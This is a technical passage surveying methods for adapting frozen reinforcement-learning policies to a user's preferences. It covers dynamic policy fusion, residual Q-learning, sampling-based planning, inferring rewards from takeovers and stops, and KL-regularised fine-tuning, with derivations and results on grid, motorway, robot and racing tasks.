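Palattuparambil and colleagues describe an agent that has to cross a grid to a target and a user who wants it to pass through a checkpoint on the way. If the agent always takes the top fused move, it picks the one with the highest task Q-value plus w times the intent Q-value, where w = T_task / T_intent. Suppose going to the checkpoint lowers the task value by 0.06 and adds one predicted visit. If w is below 0.06, the agent never goes there. If w is above 0.06, it does, but a second visit offers the same trade-off, so the agent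 goes again and circles the checkpoint until time runs out.

A fixed weight can work when the first visit loses less reward than later ones. If the checkpoint lies close to the shortest route, the first visit may lose 0.02 and a later visit 0.06, and any weight between the two produces exactly one visit. But these losses depend on the positions of the agent, the checkpoint and the target, so a weight that works for one layout can fail for another.

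The agent's position does not show whether it has already been to the checkpoint. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) has a smaller example of the same problem, in which an agent can stay in a state or leave it but gets a reward only the first time it is there. *Reward Machines* (2020) solves such problems by adding a small memory and making the reward depend on both the memory and the state. For the checkpoint, two memory values are enough, "not yet visited" and "visited". Someone who knows where the checkpoint is could do the same with fusion by using the intent policy until the agent gets there and ignoring it afterwards. This is harder for someone who has only the user's scores and doesn't know which event completes the wish.

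Scoring each run 1 if it included at least one visit and 0 otherwise, as in the viewpoint example, might also stop the circling without changing the weight. But the simulated user in these experiments gave a point for every visit, so the correct prediction was that a second visit would earn another point.

Fixed weights also fail for some preferences about amounts. Suppose a driver wants to spend at least 20 of 50 steps in the second lane and at least 20 in the third, and has no other preferences. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two counts, the best policy spends all 50 steps in the lane with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split between the two lanes, including 50 and 0, scores the same. No choice of weights singles out the splits the driver wants, so retraining on the weighted sum would not help.

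Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such cases exist and let the weights change during the run. Each requirement's weight is a multiplier that rises while the agent is behind on the requirement and falls while it is ahead. The policy receives the multipliers as an extra input, and they prove that running it this way samples actions from the optimal policy. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running tally of the requirement to the state, and penalizes the agent by a bounded amount as the tally worsens. It builds on an earlier method that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent breaks the limit.

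All of these methods train a policy to respond to the tally or multipliers. Dynamic policy fusion keeps a similar tally but uses it with two policies that weren't trained to respond to it, so the proofs don't cover this method.

### How the temperature changes

Dynamic policy fusion leaves the task policy's temperature alone and changes the intent policy's. Raising T_intent weakens the wish. The temperature depends on g, a running total of how well the agent has followed the wish:

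T_intent = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

The threshold η is the value of g at which the temperature reaches half of T_max. Below it the wish gets more weight, and above it less. A run goes as follows:

1. Set g to 0 and calculate T_intent.
2. Look up the task Q-value Q(s, a) of every action, and use the LSTM to predict the intent Q-value Q′(s, a) of every action.
3. Turn both sets into Boltzmann policies, fuse them and pick the action with the highest fused probability.
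4. Calculate the inferred reward of every action, which is Q′(s, a) minus the prediction for the previous step. Subtract the average over all actions.
5. Add the result for the chosen action to g, recalculate T_intent, carry out the action and return to step 2.

Without the subtraction in step 4, g might move in only one direction. It might never rise for a user who only dislikes certain places, because that user gives no positive scores, and it might never fall for a user who only likes certain places. After the subtraction, every state has some actions with positive values and some with negative values, unless all the predictions are equal.

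The subtraction also simplifies the calculation. The previous prediction is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the amount added to g is just

Q′(s, a) − average of Q′(s, b) over all actions b

So g adds up how much better each chosen move satisfied the user's wish than an average move in the same state would have, rather than counting visits.

### A detour, step by step

This example uses the settings that Palattuparambil and colleagues used on the grid, which are T_task = 0.4, T_min = 1, T_max = 10 and η = 0. "Go on" has a task value of 0.90 and an intent value of 0, and "detour" has a task value of 0.84 and an intent value of 1.

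| g | T_intent | Weight w | Detour: 0.84 + w | Go on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.400 | 1.240 | 0.900 | Detour |
| 0 | 5 | 0.080 | 0.920 | 0.900 | Detour |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 0.059 | 0.899 | 0.900 | Go on |
| 2 | 8.8 | 0.045 | 0.885 | 0.900 | Go on |
| Very high | 10 | 0.040 | 0.880 | 0.900 | Go on |

The agent starts at g = 0 and takes the detour. If the other three of the grid's four moves all have an intent value of 0, the average is 0.25, so the detour adds 0.75 to g, which is just enough for the agent to move on. The same state now leads to a different move because of what happened earlier, so the adapted policy can follow a preference like "visit, then move on", which a rule based only on the current position cannot.

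The change is temporary. If the next state offers the same choice, going on has an intent value of 0, compared with an average of 0.25, so g falls to 0.5. The weight rises to 0.064, and the detour again scores higher, at 0.904 to 0.900. An agent that kept facing this choice would eventually take the detour once in every four moves, as often as if it moved at random, because g can only stay near the threshold if the chosen moves are, on average, no better for the wish than an average move. But on a real grid, going on takes the agent away from the checkpoint, and going back soon loses too much reward.

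Whether the agent leaves the checkpoint also depends on T_max. The weight never falls below T_task / T_max, which is 0.04 here. If the detour lowered task value by only 0.03, it would still score higher at the highest temperature, 0.91 to 0.90, and the agent would circle as it does with a fixed weight.

### What the running total cannot tell

The rule lowers the weight of every wish as the agent fulfils it, which makes sense for a checkpoint but less for a place to avoid. Suppose one of four moves leads into a region the user dislikes and has an intent value of −1, while the other three have 0. The average is −0.25, so g rises by 0.25 each time the agent avoids the region. After 12 such moves, g is 3 and the weight has dropped from 0.08 to 0.042, so the wish now does less to keep the agent out of the region.

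Some wishes lose a little value with each further visit, which places them between wishes that never wear off and wishes that a single visit completes. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards of this kind and shows that even approximating the best policy is hard in general, including in problems small enough to list every state. Its algorithm favours steps that add the most to what the agent has already gathered. Dynamic fusion is cruder because it lowers the value of the whole wish at once, so a car that has spent a long time in the third lane also becomes less careful about avoiding the first.

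The total also contains no information about the task. If traffic keeps the car out of the third lane, g falls and the wish gets stronger, even though there is good reason to wait. The motorway settings are T_task = 0.6, T_min = 0.3, T_max = 5 and η = 0. Suppose that keeping the lane has a task value of 9. Forcing a way into the third lane has a task value of 2, because it would probably cause a collision, but it is predicted to earn 4 more lane points. At the start, w is 0.24, so forcing a way in scores 2 + 0.24 × 4 = 2.96. With five moves, each decision to keep the lane lowers g by 0.8. After four of them, T_intent is at its minimum and w is 2, so forcing a way in scores 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, more than the 9 for keeping the lane.

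T_min is the only safeguard against this. With T_min = 0.35, w could not exceed 1.71, and forcing a way in would score at most 8.9. A user setting T_min should therefore start from the trade the car must never make. The problem did not show up clearly in the published motorway tests, where dynamic fusion had 0.05 to 0.12 collisions per run, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the task policy alone.

A third weakness is that g has no upper or lower limit, a problem control engineers call integrator windup. If g has climbed to 20, the agent has to make a long series of below-average moves before the temperature changes noticeably, and a short run may end first. Palattuparambil and colleagues intended the rule to switch in both directions, but it can do so only while g is close to η.

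### Results on the grid

The grid agent sees a 40 × 40 greyscale image and gets 1 point if it reaches the target within 20 steps. The simulated user prefers one region, avoids one, or does both. Each figure is an average over 3,000 runs, 300 for each of ten random seeds.

| Wish | Policy | Visits to preferred region | Visits to unwanted region | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer | Task only | 0.09 | – | 1.00 |
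| Prefer | Intent only | 6.55 | – | 0.01 |
| Prefer | Static, T_intent = 1 | 4.99 | – | 0.28 |
| Prefer | Static, T_intent = 5 | 3.79 | – | 0.60 |
| Prefer | Dynamic | 1.46 | – | 1.00 |
| Avoid | Task only | – | 0.094 | 1.00 |
| Avoid | Intent only | – | 0.000 | 0.29 |
| Avoid | Static, T_intent = 1 | – | 0.000 | 0.97 |
| Avoid | Static, T_intent = 5 | – | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Avoid | Dynamic | – | 0.006 | 1.00 |
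| Both | Task only | 0.05 | 0.183 | 1.00 |
| Both | Intent only | 2.79 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| Both | Static, T_intent = 1 | 2.37 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| Both | Static, T_intent = 5 | 1.12 | 0.000 | 0.89 |
| Both | Dynamic | 0.27 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

In the preference rows, static fusion reached the target in only 60% of runs at the better of its two temperatures, and the researchers saw the agent return repeatedly to the preferred region. Dynamic fusion, which is meant to fix this failure, always reached the target and still visited the preferred region 1.46 times on average. That is close to ideal for a user who wants one visit, although the average could include runs with no visits.

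For avoidance, dynamic fusion brought no benefit, since static fusion at T_intent = 5 did equally well. When the user had both wishes, dynamic fusion averaged only 0.27 visits per run, so in at least 73% of runs the agent made no visits and ignored half of what the user wanted. Static fusion made four times as many visits but missed the target in about 11% of runs, a trade some users would prefer.

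### Results on the motorway and in Pong

Each motorway figure is an average over 200 runs of up to 50 steps. The preferred lane is the third and the unwanted lane is the first. Palattuparambil and colleagues state that their main results use η = 0, but for all three wishes the numbers are identical to the η = 2 rows of their sensitivity test. *Zero-shot Personalisation via Dynamic Policy Fusion*, an earlier workshop version by the same group (Shereef, Karimpanal and Rana), labels these rows η = 2 and reports η = 0 for the other environments. The table therefore gives both settings.

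| Wish | Policy | Steps in third lane | Steps in first lane | Collisions per run | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer | Task only | 10.9 | – | 0.07 | 40.25 |
| Prefer | Intent only | 31.8 | – | 0.30 | 28.45 |
| Prefer | Dynamic, η = 0 | 25.1 | – | 0.05 | 40.02 |
| Prefer | Dynamic, η = 2 | 29.9 | – | 0.06 | 39.27 |
| Avoid | Task only | – | 10.6 | 0.11 | 39.59 |
| Avoid | Intent only | – | 0.0 | 0.73 | 18.43 |
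| Avoid | Dynamic, η = 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.06 | 39.83 |
| Avoid | Dynamic, η = 2 | – | 0.2 | 0.09 | 38.80 |
| Both | Task only | 11.8 | 9.6 | 0.08 | 40.06 |
| Both | Intent only | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 24.67 |
| Both | Dynamic, η = 0 | 21.5 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 38.50 |
| Both | Dynamic, η = 2 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 39.15 |

The wrong label doesn't weaken the main result. With η = 2, the car spent 29.9 steps in the third lane instead of 10.9, and its task score fell from 40.25 to 39.27. With η = 0, it spent 25.1 steps there and the score fell by 0.23. That drop is smaller than the random variation in the results, since the task policy's score ranged from 39.59 to 40.25 even though that policy ignores the user's wish. Anyone who copies the stated setting should expect about five fewer steps in the third lane than the headline figure of 29.9.

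These are the method's best results. The car got most of the lane time that the intent policy achieved alone, with about a fifth of that policy's collision rate. The combination was easy, though, because a car can usually drive just as fast in the third lane.

In Pong, the user wants the paddle to stay near the centre. Dynamic fusion raised the share of time it spent there from 8% to 56%, compared with 90% for the intent policy alone. The task score fell from 0.57 to 0.48. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a game that reaches the limit of 1,000 steps as 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means more wins than losses. This small drop eliminated the task policy's advantage over its opponent, from winning 14 percentage points more games than it lost to losing 4 points more than it won. The intent policy alone lost every game and scored 0.

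### Is it the changing weight that helps?

Only the grid environment has results for static fusion, so the published figures don't show whether a fixed temperature would have done as well on the motorway or in Pong.

On the motorway, the temperature may get close to its maximum early in the run. Suppose the car's moves are on average 0.2 points better for the user's wish than the average move. After 15 steps, g is 3, and with η = 0 the temperature is 4.8 out of a maximum of 5. For the remaining 35 steps, the rule hardly differs from static fusion at T_intent = 5. The LSTM's actual predictions may be larger or smaller than in this example, which would make the temperature rise faster or slower.

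Even on the grid, the comparison is incomplete. Dynamic fusion starts at a temperature of 5, the same as the better static policy, and moves towards 10 as soon as the agent follows the wish, so it gives the wish less weight than the static policy does for much of the run. Raising the fixed temperature from 1 to 5 increased the task score from 0.28 to 0.60, and a fixed temperature of 8 or 10 might have increased it further. Palattuparambil and colleagues report that 5 was the best of a range of temperatures across all three wishes, but they give results only for 1 and 5. Shereef and colleagues instead say that 5 was chosen to match the starting temperature of dynamic fusion. A fair test would be to run static fusion at many temperatures, plot task score against visits, and check whether dynamic fusion lies above the curve.

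The sensitivity tests don't isolate the effect of changing the weight during a run either, because a higher η makes the wish stronger both at the start and later. On the motorway, the starting weight is 0.24 with η = 0, 0.45 with η = 1 and 1.01 with η = 2. Palattuparambil and colleagues conclude that with a higher η, the car spends more time in the preferred lane and less in the unwanted one. Only the user with both wishes saw this with each increase in η. For the other two users, results were slightly worse at η = 1 than at η = 0, and improved only at η = 2.

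The tests of T_max used the user with both wishes and η = 0. Raising T_max from 5 to 10, 15, 25 and 35 increased the time in the unwanted lane from 0.9 to 2.0, 3.4, 4.7 and 5.3 steps. This fits the concern that a weaker wish later in the run gives less protection. Time in the preferred lane fell from 21.5 steps to 19.2, 17.6 and 9.5, then rose to 14.4 at the highest setting. At T_max = 25, the car spent less time in the third lane than it does under the task policy alone. Task scores hardly changed, so on the motorway a high T_max made the car follow the user's wishes less closely with almost no benefit to the task. On the grid, a low T_max can leave the agent circling. The right value depends on the environment, and the researchers chose theirs by trial and error.

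The simulated user limits what any of these tests can show. The same count of visits or lane steps both trained the intent policy and measured its success. The experiments did not include a person who wants one stop at the checkpoint and is annoyed by a second, or someone whose wish changes during a drive. Palattuparambil and colleagues list the changing wish as a limitation, since their method can change how much a wish counts but not the wish the network learned.

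### Continuous actions and fixed weights

Dynamic fusion needs a list of actions to compare, so it works for five motorway moves but not for a steering angle. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, fuse policies whose actions follow a normal distribution. They raise the frozen task policy to the power α and the second policy to the power 1 − α, which gives the geometric mean when α = 0.5. The result is another normal distribution:

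1/σ² = α/σ₁² + (1 − α)/σ₂²

μ = σ²(αμ₁/σ₁² + (1 − α)μ₂/σ₂²)

Suppose the task policy steers at 0° with a standard deviation of 1°, and the intent policy steers at 10° with a standard deviation of 3°. With α = 0.5, the fused policy steers at 1°, much closer to the task policy's angle because the task policy has the narrower distribution. If both policies had a standard deviation of 1°, the fused policy would steer at 5°.

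The researchers tested this and related ways of combining policies on four simulated tasks, each with three goals, such as speed or efficiency. Even when they chose the best setting for each case afterwards, the best combined policy beat the task policy in only four of the 12 cases. It made no clear difference in five and did worse in three. The gains were between 55 and 144 points of return, and the losses were between 291 and 2,030. All three losses came with the speed goal, where the task policy was already close to its top speed and pushing for more made the robot unstable. The method did better as protection against a bad second policy. When the researchers made that policy noisy or random, the fused policy stayed close to the task policy, while simply mixing the two failed badly.

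In these tests α stayed the same throughout each run, but the formula also allows g to set α at every step. Computing g would then require estimating the average over all actions from a sample of possible steering angles. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) also uses a fixed weight to combine two trained robot policies. It tests 11 weights from 0 to 1 in new runs and keeps the one with the highest success rate.

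### Learning when to shift the weight

Another group of methods trains a second policy to set the weights. In *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), a simulated character imitates recorded human movements, with seven separate rewards for qualities such as accurate joint angles and smoothness. Each training run uses a random set of weights, which the policy receives as an input, so one trained policy can produce many compromises between the rewards. A high-level policy then adjusts the weights while the character moves, because the best compromise can change within a single movement.

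Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach for a four-legged robot that must keep to a commanded speed without dropping the loose boxes stacked on its back. They first train a policy that accepts any weighting of the two goals, then freeze it and train an adjuster that uses the robot's own motion sensors to choose the weighting. To prevent unstable switching, the adjuster changes the weighting only once every four control steps (0.08 seconds), and training penalises abrupt changes. The penalty is smaller when the robot's posture or commands change quickly, so the adjuster can still react.

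In one run over a steep slope, the weight given to protecting the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as it walked on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. Unlike g, the adjuster responds to the current situation, so it can protect the boxes whenever the ground is difficult, however well it has protected them before.

In 80 real-world trials, the robot succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with one fixed reward. In simulation, Namura and colleagues compared the adjuster with the fixed weighting that worked best in hindsight for each type of terrain and number of boxes. These fixed weightings succeeded in 73.8% of runs on average, and the adjuster in 69.9%. A single fixed weighting for all conditions was also competitive. Changing the weights during a run therefore did not succeed more often than well-chosen fixed weights,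 but it removed the need to test every weighting on every terrain first.

Neither method works with an ordinary task policy, because the base policy must learn to respond to weights during its own training. A fused pair of policies has a suitable input, T_intent, so someone with a simulator could train an adjuster to set it while keeping both policies frozen. This training would need one reward for the task and another for the user's preference. If the original task reward is unavailable, a hand-written rule such as the one based on g is easier to apply.

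## Adding the preference while planning ahead

Fusion adds up two futures that one car cannot both have, and changing the weight during a run does not correct this. An alternative is to drop the intent policy and work out the future of a single car that pursues both the task and the user's preference at every later step.

### The policy customisation problem

Li and colleagues stated this problem in June 2023 and named it policy customisation. It starts from a task policy π that is optimal under the maximum-entropy objective, with temperature α, for an unknown reward r. The user's wish takes the form of a residual reward r_R, for example 0.5 for every step in the third lane. The aim is to find the best maximum-entropy policy for

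ωr + r_R

where the weight ω sets how much the original task still counts.

A reward that someone has fitted to a user's comparisons can serve directly as r_R, without the conversion into Q-values that fusion needs.

### Deriving residual Q-learning

The optimal Q-values for the original task satisfy a Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of the next state s′:

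Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, b) / α)

Because π is the Boltzmann policy for these Q-values,

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s)

The combined task has its own Q-values and its own temperature, written with a hat:

Q̂(s, a) = ωr(s, a) + r_R(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]

Now define the residual Q-value as the difference Q_R = Q̂ − ωQ. Subtracting ω times the first equation from the third cancels the unknown reward:

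Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′) − ωV(s′)]

V̂ and V still depend on r. To remove them, write Q̂ in the next state as Q_R + ωQ and replace Q using the second equation:

Q̂(s′, a′) = Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′) + ωV(s′)

The last term is the same for every action, so it comes out of the sum that defines V̂:

V̂(s′) = ωV(s′) + α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′)) / α̂)

Inserting this cancels ωV(s′). With ω′ = ωα, what remains is

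Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γE[α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′)) / α̂)]

This equation contains only the residual reward and the task policy's probabilities. The adapted policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp((Q_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s)) / α̂). Because α appears only in the product ω′, its own value isn't needed, but someone still has to choose ω′.

Suppose the earlier car, with its T = 0.6 probabilities, has one more decision after this one. Each step in the third lane earns 0.5, γ is 0.9 and ω is 1. The task policy keeps the car in the third lane with probability 0.9 and moves it there from another lane with probability 0.245. The next state is worth 0.6 × log(0.9 × exp(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.1) = 0.465 if the car has moved to the third lane, and 0.166 if it has not.

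| Move | Task policy | 0.6 log π | Residual Q-value | Adapted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.665 | −0.245 | 0.149 | 0.406 |
| Move to third lane | 0.245 | −0.844 | 0.919 | 0.539 |
| Slow down | 0.090 | −1.445 | 0.149 | 0.055 |

Keeping the lane would still be the most probable move if only the immediate 0.5 were counted, with a probability of 0.504 against 0.428 for moving over. Looking one step further ahead makes the car more likely to move over.

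Combining the first two equations shows why log-probabilities can replace the missing reward:

α log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the original reward with potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. Solving the maximum-entropy problem with r_R + ω′ log π as the reward therefore gives the same adapted policy.

### Why this is exact where fusion is approximate

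Because the residual equation includes the log-probability inside the sum, a later move contributes much only if it serves the preference and the task policy doesn't give it a very low probability. Without that term, the equation would give the Q-value of a car that pursues only the preference from the next step on, which is the value that fusion adds. At the junction where fusion turned left, a car using the residual Q-values correctly turns right.

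Li and colleagues show that a common fine-tuning method, which limits divergence from the old policy at each update, makes the same approximation as fusion. They compared it with residual Q-learning on a simulated parking task, where the user wants the car not to touch the lines of the parking space. With the approximate method, the car touched the lines more often, and it parked successfully less often than with the unmodified policy.

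The exact method needs the expectation over s′, which requires knowing what each move leads to. Two of Li and colleagues' algorithms learn this from transitions, using one network for Q_R and, where actions are continuous, another for the new policy. In principle, they could use stored transitions. The 2,000 motorway logs would supply up to 100,000 transitions, but Q_R would be unreliable for moves the logs don't cover.

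The third algorithm searches a tree of possible futures at every decision. It extends the tree using the formula for the adapted policy, with some random exploration. At the end of each branch, it simulates the task policy driving on in the model and adds up the residual reward. These totals are too low or too high where the adapted policy would drive differently, but their influence shrinks as the tree grows.

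Li and colleagues tested both approaches on a three-lane motorway with a user who prefers the rightmost lane. Lane position runs from 0 (leftmost) to 1 (rightmost).

| Policy | Success | Task reward | Average lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 97.2% | 44.7 | 0.46 |
| Residual Q-learning | 97.2% | 42.2 | 0.97 |
| Tree search, no training | 98.0% | 42.7 | 0.96 |
| Trained on both rewards | 96.4% | 42.0 | 0.97 |

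Both methods matched the policy trained on the true combined reward, without access to the original reward. The tree search had an advantage because it used the simulator's exact dynamics, and its figures come from 100 runs instead of 4,000. In the parking task, the share of runs in which the car stayed clear of the lines rose from 57.6% to 96.1%, while parking success fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

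Results were weaker in a task where a car with a small engine climbs a hill and the user dislikes backward pushes. Residual learning reduced backward pushes from 42.3 to 37.9 per run, but training on both rewards reduced them to 27.9. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to approximation errors in the networks, which do not solve the exact equation perfectly.

### Planning when actions are continuous

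A tree cannot branch on every possible steering angle. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang and colleagues use random sampling instead. Their method repeats these steps at each decision:

1. Let the task policy drive in a model of the environment for a few steps, and record its most probable actions as a first plan.
2. Make hundreds or thousands of variants by adding random noise to the plan.
3. Predict where each variant leads and add up r_R + ω′ log π over its steps, with a small correction for the noise.
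4. Weight each variant by exp(score / λ), where a small λ favours the best ones, and shift the plan by the weighted average of the noise.
5. Carry out the first action, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

Suppose there are only two variants, one steering 4° further left with a score of 2 and one steering 2° further right with a score of 1. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 88% and 12%, so the car steers 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 2 = 3.3° further left.

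Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling can approximate the maximum-entropy optimum, but the proof assumes deterministic dynamics, no discounting, noise of unlimited size and a correct value for the plan's final state. Their experiments used small noise and no final-state value, so the planner improves on the task policy's actions locally and doesn't search for the best plan overall.

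They tested it on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to limit the angle of its hind leg, as if a motor had failed. Swimmer had to limit the angle of one joint, Hopper had to jump higher, and Ant had to move sideways as well as forwards. The table gives the total of the task reward and the residual reward, averaged over 500 runs.

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Ant |
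|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified task policy | 1,001 | −245 | 7,253 | 6,334 |
| Planning on the residual reward alone | 1,940 | −59 | 7,367 | 6,104 |
| Residual-MPPI | 1,936 | −60 | 7,363 | 6,847 |
| Residual learning, 200,000 steps | −265 | −209 | 3,543 | −1,176 |
| Residual learning, 4 million steps | 2,185 | −11 | 7,683 | 6,963 |
| Full training on both rewards | 2,150 | −4 | 7,825 | 7,409 |

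Residual-MPPI beat the unmodified policy in all four tests. It closed about 80% of the gap between that policy and full training for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, half of it for Ant and a fifth for Hopper. Its dynamics model was trained on 200,000 steps of data according to the training settings and the comparison with residual learning, but on 2,000 according to another passage. Residual learning did worse than the planner in all four tests when it had 200,000 steps of data, but better in all four when it had 20 times as much.

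The Swimmer totals are misleading. The two policies trained longest earned almost no task reward, so they met the joint limit by hardly swimming. The planner kept 276 of the original 346 points of task reward while reducing the joint angle from 0.59 to 0.34. A user who cares about swimming would probably prefer the planner, despite its lower total.

The log-probabilities helped only in the Ant test. In the other three tests, planning on the residual reward alone worked just as well, and the settings explain why. For HalfCheetah, ω′ was 0.0000001, so an action with a log-probability of −10 lost only a millionth of a point, while the leg penalty was about 1.4 points per step under the task policy. The robot kept running because the search started from the task policy's actions and added little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1. For Ant, ω′ was 0.01 and the preference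 conflicts with the task. Without the log-probabilities, the robot gave up too much forward movement.

Wang and colleagues also tried planning with the original reward, which did worse than Residual-MPPI on every robot. They explain that a plan of two to eight steps misses the long-term effects of an action, whereas log-probabilities include them. That fits the shaping formula above, but it can't be the whole explanation, because planning with the residual reward alone also beat planning with the original reward on every robot.

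### Racing in real time

Wang and colleagues gave the log-probabilities much more weight, with ω′ set to 3, when they applied the planner to GT Sophy, the racing policy that cuts across the grass. The game runs in real time and accepts ten commands per second, so the planner had a tenth of a second to evaluate 500 plans of 15 steps for each command. It did this on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

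| Policy | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the track per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy unmodified | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Planner, model from about 2,000 laps | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Planner, model updated with about 100 more laps | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual learning, more than 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner removed 95% of the off-track steps and added about five seconds to the lap. Residual learning stayed on the track more reliably, but it drove down the middle and lost 12 seconds. The better choice depends on how much the user minds leaving the track. Planning with only the residual reward could not finish a lap, and neither could planning with a hand-written version of the full reward.

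The task policy's laps cover only its own racing line, so Wang and colleagues added noise to its actions to collect training data for the model away from that line. They also trained the model to predict several steps ahead, because small errors grow as a plan gets longer. The extra 100 laps came from the adapted car, which visits places that the original seldom reached. Sampling hundreds of plans also makes the planner more likely to choose one that scores well only because of an error in the model, or in a residual reward inferred from a user.

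### Inferring the residual reward from takeovers

So far the residual reward has been known. *MEReQ* infers it from the interventions of a user who takes over when the policy does something they dislike and hands control back when satisfied. It assumes the user's reward is the original reward plus a weighted sum of chosen features, such as being in the right lane, and it estimates only those weights.

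To set the weights, the method compares how often each feature occurs while the user is in control with how often it occurs under the current policy in a simulator. If the user spends 80% of the steps in the right lane and the policy spends 30%, the weight for that lane goes up. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy, and the method repeats the comparison. Once the weights settle, the user supervises the new policy, and the process ends when the user is in control for less than a set share of the time.

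An alternative method infers the user's whole reward, starting from the same task policy. The table shows how many steps of user control each method needed before that share fell below 5%.

| Task | User | *MEReQ* | Inferring the whole reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, right lane | Program | 2,252 | 4,330 |
| Pushing a bottle near its base | Program | 2,342 | 2,976 |
| Motorway, right lane | Person | 654 | 1,270 |
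| Pushing a bottle near its base | Person | 423 | 564 |

For people, the savings were 49% and 25%. These averages come from three trials per method, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for the program's bottle task, so the motorway result is more convincing. But the motorway test also favoured the method, because the researchers told the person to keep to the right lane and gave the algorithm a feature for exactly that. If no feature described the preference, the method would have nothing suitable to weight.

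The researchers also tried assuming that the user approved of the program's behaviour during most of each stretch in which the user did not take over. This reduced the program's work from 3,338 steps to 2,342 in the bottle task but did not help on the motorway. A user who does not take over may approve of the behaviour or may just be slow to react.

### Avoiding interventions is not enough

An emergency stop takes less effort than a takeover, but it shows only that something was wrong, not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* examines how much a policy can learn from stops alone. In one test, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Similarly, if a user dislikes the first lane of the motorway, a car that parks would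 avoid every stop.

The remedy is to give a reward of −1 for each stop and penalise the policy for diverging from the task policy:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(−stopₜ − βD(π̂‖π))]

Here D is the KL divergence in each state and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is weak and some policy avoids all stops, the solution is the best stop-free policy under the reward log π. The lander then tends to land, because the task policy gives landing manoeuvres a higher probability. For any β, the exact solution causes fewer stops than the task policy, unless the task policy already causes as few as possible. Rewarding randomness alone does not guarantee this and can make stops more frequent.

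In simulated landing, running and walking tasks, this method consistently beat one that only avoided interventions. The margin was largest when stops gave little information and the task policy was good. The method also worked when stops were delayed or randomly wrong. The strength β could vary by a factor of about ten without much harm, which is useful when nobody can measure the original reward. All the supervisors were programs, so it is still unknown how well the method works with people's habits.

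The method depends on the task policy containing information that the stops don't provide. To check this, the researchers trained a starting policy only to avoid stops. It succeeded in nearly half its runs, and adaptation hardly changed that rate. They also proved that no rule for choosing among stop-free policies is best for every possible task.

### The link to KL-regularised training

That objective is residual Q-learning with the stops as the residual reward. The link holds for other residual rewards too. Fine-tuning methods, including those for language models, commonly give the policy a reward minus a KL penalty:

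r_R − β log(π̂ / π) = r_R + β log π − β log π̂

On average, the last term is β times the entropy of the new policy. The remaining terms, r_R + β log π, form the same reward as in policy customisation, with β as both ω′ and the new temperature. Wang and colleagues conclude in *Residual Policy Gradient* that if the task policy is optimal at temperature β, training with the KL penalty maximises r + r_R. The penalty therefore restores the original reward as well as keeping the new policy close to the old one.

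If the task policy is not optimal, the same number may not work as both ω′ and the temperature, so the two can differ. The test used policy-gradient training, which adjusts the network directly towards actions that earned more reward than expected. It retrained a copy of the task policy for 5 million steps, while the frozen original supplied log π. The preferences resemble those in the planning tests, but the rewards have different scales. The table gives total reward for the best of five training runs.

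| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified task policy | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| Trained on the residual reward alone | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| Separate ω′ and temperature | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Full training on both rewards | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

For Hopper, every form of adaptation was worse than leaving the policy alone. The robot jumped slightly higher but lost at least a fifth of its task reward. The plain KL penalty also made Ant worse. In theory, Ant's ω′ should have been 0.0001, the temperature of its original training, but the better result used 0.01. The formula was therefore a poor guide to the weight, which needed tuning.

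The equivalences are also less reliable in practice than in theory. Li and colleagues' training algorithm failed on the parking task both with a KL penalty and with log π as an ordinary reward, although residual Q-learning solved the same task.

### When the task policy is not optimal or gives no probabilities

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proves that any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward α log π. The derivation therefore holds for any such policy. But it preserves the reward implied by the policy's probabilities, which may not match the task its designers had in mind.

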